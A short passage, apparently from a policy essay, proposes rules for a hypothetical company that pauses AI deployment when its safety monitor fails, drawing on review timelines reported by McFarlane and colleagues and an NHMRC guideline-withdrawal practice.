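McFarlane and colleagues found that reviews took an average of 29 days from trigger to update, even with an expert panel on call. That is almost a third of the quarter, so the invented company pauses immediately when the monitor fails, and the panel decides afterwards whether to continue the pause.

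The last row follows a practice of NHMRC, which withdraws its approval from guidelines that nobody has reviewed for five years. If the panel never meets, the company loses its permission to deploy, so it has a reason to make sure the panel meets. A pause needs a different rule, because the company could wait for it to expire. Waiting doesn't strengthen the case for deployment. Pausing for ten quarters could forgo 999 units of benefit, but deploying for ten quarters would also carry about ten times the risk of deploying for one. The pause should therefore end when the company has the trial results it paused to get, and if it has none by 31 March, the panel should ask why.
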